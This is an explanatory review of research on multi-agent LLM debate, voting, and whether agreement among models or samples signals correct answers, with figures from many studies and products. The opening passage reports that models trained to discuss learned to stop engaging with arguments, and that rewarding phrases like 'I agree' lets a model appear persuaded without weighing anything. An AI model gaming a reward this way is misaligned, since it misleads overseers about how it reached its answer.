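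As a side effect of the training, some models learned to stop responding to the others' arguments and give only a final answer. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". A model can use such phrases without weighing an argument, so the transcripts may make the exchange look more thoughtful than it was.

Choi and colleagues changed the rules of discussion without changing the models. Under one rule, each copy adopts the previous majority answer with 30% probability. Under another, copies whose answer matches the majority must keep it. After two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, the two rules did about equally well, better than ordinary discussion but slightly worse than a plain vote over the first answers. The second rule can hardly improve on that vote, because if three of five copies agree at the start and must keep their answer, no later argument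 can change the result.

In a third version, any copy that gave the right answer kept it for all remaining rounds. The team averaged 82.9% after five rounds. This rule needs the answer key, so the score is only an upper bound. It also gives little evidence about persuasion. Copies with wrong answers can try again in every round and right answers can't be lost, so the score would rise even if the copies were guessing.

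### When a correct minority prevails

Discussion can beat the first vote only if right minorities win often enough to make up for the wrong minorities that also win. Suppose three models split two to one on a yes/no question, and the majority is right in a share m of such splits. Discussion improves the team's answer when

(1 − m) × chance that a right minority wins > m × chance that a wrong minority wins

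If the majority is right in 60% of splits, the lone model's answer has to be adopted more than 1.5 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong for discussion to beat voting. ReConcile's convincing samples could help a minority answer whether it is right or wrong.

To persuade the majority, a model with the right answer first has to keep it. In one set of debates in *SLMJury* (2026) between three copies of Qwen3-4B, a right model gave in to the others in 35–40% of the cases that began with disagreement. The majority also has to be able to recognise a better argument, which the weakest models in the logic puzzles rarely did. The task probably matters too. Another model can catch a wrong solution to a logic puzzle by finding the statement it contradicts, but a misconception about economics may be harder to check. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) tested three discussion methods on questions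 that most copies of Qwen3-8B had got wrong at first, and all three scored below 10% in economics.

Discussion occasionally produces a right answer that no model gave at first. When Bertalanič and Fortuna teamed five copies of Llama with five of Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one member was initially right on 54% of the problems, but the team solved 62% after discussion. So on at least 8% of the problems, the team reached a right answer that no member had started with. On MMLU-Hard, the same team scored 48% after discussion, between the 45% scored by the Llama copies and the 62% scored by the Ministral copies.

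An outside judge does not reliably recover a correct answer held by a minority of the models. Shu describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which a language model read the whole discussion and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, so the group would have done better without it. A classifier trained to intervene cautiously was correct in 81.2% of its reversals.

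Newer models seem to change their answers less often under pressure from other models, but they also seem harder to correct. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. Ordering one model to oppose another's message raised the share of recipients that changed their option from 6.4% to only 7.7%.

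## Agreement between models as a sign of correctness

Even where discussion does little to improve accuracy, agreement among the models might help a user decide which answers to trust. Models that get a question wrong often give different wrong answers, so agreement should be some evidence of correctness. That evidence is weaker the more often the whole panel gives the same wrong answer.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

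If three models each answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They agree on 52% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose a tenth of the questions contain a trap that catches all three models. To keep its overall accuracy at 80%, each model must be right on 8/9 of the remaining questions, where errors are still independent. All three are right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% of questions and wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%. A unanimous answer is now right 86.2% of the time.

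| | Independent errors | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| A two-to-one majority is right | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| The majority vote is right overall | 89.6% | 86.9% |

The trap makes the panel look better because the models agree more often. It also makes a split vote slightly more reliable than a unanimous one, since any disagreement shows that the question is not a trap. Adding models doesn't help. Ten models of this kind would agree on 38% of questions and be right on only 73% of those, because all ten are rarely right together but still all give the same wrong answer to a trap question.

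Real traps seldom catch every model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the less extreme case. The share of questions on which M models all give the same wrong answer is

sᴹ × Πⱼ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0, …, M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. On yes/no questions, s is 1. The errors in the trap example have a correlation of 0.44, for which the formula gives 7.7%, not 10.1%, and a unanimous answer would be right 89.5% of the time. The results differ because Liu assumes that difficulty varies smoothly between questions. Even someone who knew the models' accuracy and correlation could therefore only estimate what their agreement was worth.

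### How often unanimous panels are wrong

Liu also measured it, with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answering separately:

| Benchmark | All four give the same wrong answer | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On GPQA, all four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and they were wrong on 6 of those. To judge how reliable a unanimous answer is, a user therefore needs to know how often the models agree, as well as how often they agree on a wrong answer.

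The two lower figures may be underestimates. The panel's majority vote scored only 37% on GPQA, while the much smaller models in Parulekar and colleagues' experiment reached 57%. If the software misread some answers, it may have marked correct unanimous answers as wrong. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous answers were right about twice as often as the panel's answers overall.

Results are similar for repeated runs of a single model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models carried out multi-step tasks, and the researchers accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. For Llama, Claude and GPT-5, the accepted answers were 87–88% accurate, 6 to 14 percentage points above the baselines, but 38% to 46% of the tasks were left without an answer. Voting over the same runs raised accuracy by at most two points. An early mistake often led every run to a wrong answer,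 and 61% of Claude's errors were consistent across runs.

How well agreement indicates correctness depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On MedQA, the medical licensing benchmark, all eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level medical questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A user with a new question may not know which set it resembles, and so may not know how much to trust eight matching answers.

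### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a mistake self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their mistakes was therefore self-consistent, which makes the model appear certain when it is wrong.

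Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, because these have no variation to detect. Some scores fell below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little, so the method rates them as more suspect than the constant errors.

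Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This is encouraging for mixed panels, although the Llama model was five times larger and would have got many of these questions right anyway. The result is compatible with the high rates of matching wrong answers on multiple-choice leaderboards, because those rates cover only questions that both models missed.

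Tan and colleagues used this by training a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with one for the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, to 0.845 with a Llama of the same size, and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Most of the gain came from using a larger model, and only a little from using a different family.

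The method requires access to a model's internals and training questions with known answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) needs no training. A second model reads the first model's answer, and software checks how low a probability the second model assigns to each token. On MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, this flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It can't flag a misconception that both models share.

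The test's format can also contribute to strong agreement within one model. Ding had GPT-4.1 answer GPQA questions 50 times each, without asking it to reason step by step. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the samples matched, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the corresponding error rate was 28%. When Ding reordered the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options is an easy check, since agreement that depends on their order is weak evidence about the content.

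Wrong answers can agree this strongly without any unusual link between the samples. If a model has a 90% chance of giving a particular wrong answer to a question, ten independent samples will contain nine copies of it on average. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement such preferences explain. For every question, they estimated the model's preferences from its other runs, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and computed

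φ = simulated agreement in wrong runs / observed agreement in wrong runs

where agreement is the share of samples that match the run's most common answer. For five open models, φ was about 1, so fixed preferences explained essentially all of it. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, φ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME, a mathematics competition.

The remainder for GPT-4.1 may come from how Ding collected the data. The 53 participants wrote their own prompts, which could change the model's preferences from run to run. A simulation that included such changes more than accounted for the gap. Either way, taking more samples doesn't test whether a preference is correct.

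### Ten graders with the evidence of three or four

Developers often use language models to grade other models' responses, and treat agreement between the graders as proof that the verdict is correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested this with five small open models, each given two different prompts, for a total of ten graders. Each grader picked the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so by the formula for effective votes, the ten graders were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones.

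If ten graders each judge 100 pairs of responses, an ordinary statistical test treats the 1,000 votes as independent and overstates the certainty of the result. The paper's main correction is to average the votes on each pair and test the 100 averages instead. In one example, the same votes gave a z-score of 2.03 with the ordinary test, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, and 1.52 with the corrected one. Over many samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, the ordinary test found a significant difference that the corrected test did not 28% of the time. For mathematics questions, this happened at most 2% of the time.

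The researchers also tried to correct the vote itself. They chose which verdicts to keep using a score that gives less credit for agreement between graders whose errors are correlated. On eight fact-checking datasets, this was never more precise than a majority vote. Accounting for the correlation improved the estimate of how certain a result was, but not the choice of verdict.

A panel can be accurate even if its effective number of votes is small. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders, because they tended to err on the same pairs. But each was right about 92% of the time, and their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 60.3% for the majority of the ten open graders (counting ties as wrong). Agreement among the three strong models adds little to the verdict of one of them, but it is a better sign of correctness than agreement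 among the ten open graders.

Agreement between models is a weaker guide on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' ratings of answers in eight Indian languages with human ratings. The models' scores for how natural the language was had a correlation of 0.36 with each other, the same as between humans, but only 0.21 with the humans' scores. The correlation between models and humans rose to 0.42 when they rated whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check, close to the 0.47 between humans.

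*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap when three models classified students' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human reference. The two human raters reached only about 0.6 before settling their differences, so some categories must have been hard to tell apart.

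### Agreement before and after discussion

All of these measurements use answers that the models gave separately. Unanimity after a discussion is weaker evidence of correctness, because the answers are no longer independent. Suppose the three independent 80% models discuss their answers and a lone dissenter always gives in. They now agree on every question and are right on 89.6% of them. Their answers are right 98.5% of the time when they agreed from the start, and 80% of the time when discussion produced the agreement. A user who sees only the final consensus can't tell which kind of agreement it is. In Shu's experiment with computer programs, discussion similarly made nearly all the verdicts unanimous but hardly changed their accuracy.

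The time a panel takes to agree also helps indicate whether its answer is right. In the medical system that Wang, Wang and Yang studied, when the eight samples disagree, the system searches for medical documents and the model answers again, for up to eight rounds. The later the samples reached a consensus, the more often it was wrong. Harder questions take longer, so this doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors, but a late consensus deserves less trust than an immediate one. A score based on the history of votes and searches reached 0.696 at separating right from wrong consensus, on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing. The final level of agreement scored 0.512.

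A user can tell from ReConcile's records whether the models agreed before any discussion. In a run that ended after three calls, the models gave the same answer independently, while a run of six or nine calls began with a split. Showing the original votes beside the team answer would require no extra model calls.

### Stated confidence

ReConcile's weight table is meant to offset overconfidence, which can be extreme. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's discussions on GSM-Hard, copies of Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1% but were right 14.4% of the time. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every copy stated the same confidence. ReConcile's table would give each copy in such a team the same weight, so its weighted vote would be a plain majority vote.

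Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) had groups of models discuss both their answers and their confidence, and reported in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* that this could improve accuracy and calibration together. Later results are less favourable. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 5.5 points over discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points, to near 90%, over those that ended with a wrong one.

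*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested panels of model judges, many of them made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges' average confidence fell by 3 to 5 points after a debate and recovered only partly when they deliberated. Lower confidence helps a user only if it falls further for wrong answers than for right ones. After deliberation, confidence in the panels of identical judges was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.44 and 0.48), while in the mixed panels it still helped somewhat.

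Bertalanič and Fortuna's controls also suggest that discussion makes stated confidence a weaker sign of correctness. When copies of Qwen revised alone on MMLU-Hard, their confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but after discussion it was only 1.4 points higher. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the gap was 9.3 points after revising alone and 7.4 after discussion. If a system uses stated confidence at all, the numbers from before the discussion are probably better to keep.

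Agreement between samples isn't clearly a better sign of correctness than stated confidence. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found a correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the uncertainty was too large to rank them. There was also no readable confidence for 11 of the questions.

### Sending only some questions to discussion

A system can also use agreement to decide where to use more computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree. The rule used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

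Hu and colleagues, in their study of debate-safe cases, examined whether a vote can identify the questions that need discussion. They took three samples from one model on each of 300 MuSiQue questions, and separately ran a debate between two copies of the model, with a moderator. The table counts the questions on which the debate corrected the vote or replaced a right answer with a wrong one:

| Model | Three samples | Questions | Debate helped | Debate hurt | Net |
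|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| | Two to one | 99 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| | All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Ministral 3 8B | All agree | 98 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| | Two to one | 109 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| | All differ | 93 | 14 | 9 | +5 |

Debate had a net benefit only when all three samples differed. For Llama, it rarely did harm there, which is why Hu and colleagues call these cases safe. But they contained only 16 of the 47 questions on which debate helped. The other 31 were among the questions with a majority, mixed with a slightly larger number on which debate did harm, and nothing in the vote distinguished the two. (The paper's abstract describes these 31, or 66%, as unanimous wrong votes, but only 17 were unanimous.)

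Debate is safer when a model's samples all differ, largely because the vote then has few right answers for debate to overturn. When Llama's samples all differed, the vote was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions, and debate lost 2 of those right answers. Ministral's vote was right on about 18 of 93, and debate lost 9, or half. So debate wasn't especially likely to preserve a right answer in these cases.

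Debating only the three-way splits gave 45.0% accuracy for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each. Both gains are within the margin of error. A perfect choice between vote and debate on every question would have reached 56% and 58%. Debating after any disagreement, as ReConcile does, would have given less, 44.0% and 48.0%, because it also debates the two-to-one splits. But each test used copies of one small model, and a dissenting answer from a different model may be more useful. Three-way splits can't occur on yes/no questions.

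A system needs something other than a vote count to find unanimous mistakes. Hu and colleagues asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The prompt's wording may have caused this, but the test was useless for choosing questions because it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

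Wang, Wang and Yang had more success with actual evidence. Their software searches for documents that contradict a unanimous answer, shows them to the model and samples eight new answers. Depending on the benchmark, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. They combined this test with a check on whether the eight original explanations supported each other. On MedQA, the combined method answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for answering all of them. These figures imply that about four in five of the withheld answers were right. Withholding that many right answers may be acceptable in medicine but not in many other uses.

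### Products that show where models agree

Several companies now show users where models agree. Microsoft offers a Model Council in Copilot's Researcher tool to customers in an early-access programme. It gives the same question to research agents based on GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. On its page, Microsoft promises "higher confidence" but doesn't say how often points made in both reports are correct.

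TestingCatalog reported in March 2026 that Microsoft's Critique, a related feature in which one model drafts a report and another reviews it, scored 13.88% above a Perplexity system using Claude Opus 4.6 on DRACO, a test of research quality. That result measures reviewing and revising, so it doesn't show how reliable agreement is in Model Council.

Perplexity, an AI search company, has a Model Council. According to CIOL, a technology news site, it highlights agreement and divergence as signals of confidence, uncertainty and possible blind spots. *The Star Chamber*, from Mozilla.ai, does something similar for programmers. It sends code to models from several providers and groups their comments by how many models raised them.

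Keeping disagreements visible helps users see which points to check, which a single merged answer does not. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two research agents may have read the same web page, in which case their agreement reflects only one source. Comparing their citations would reveal this more reliably than counting the models that agree.
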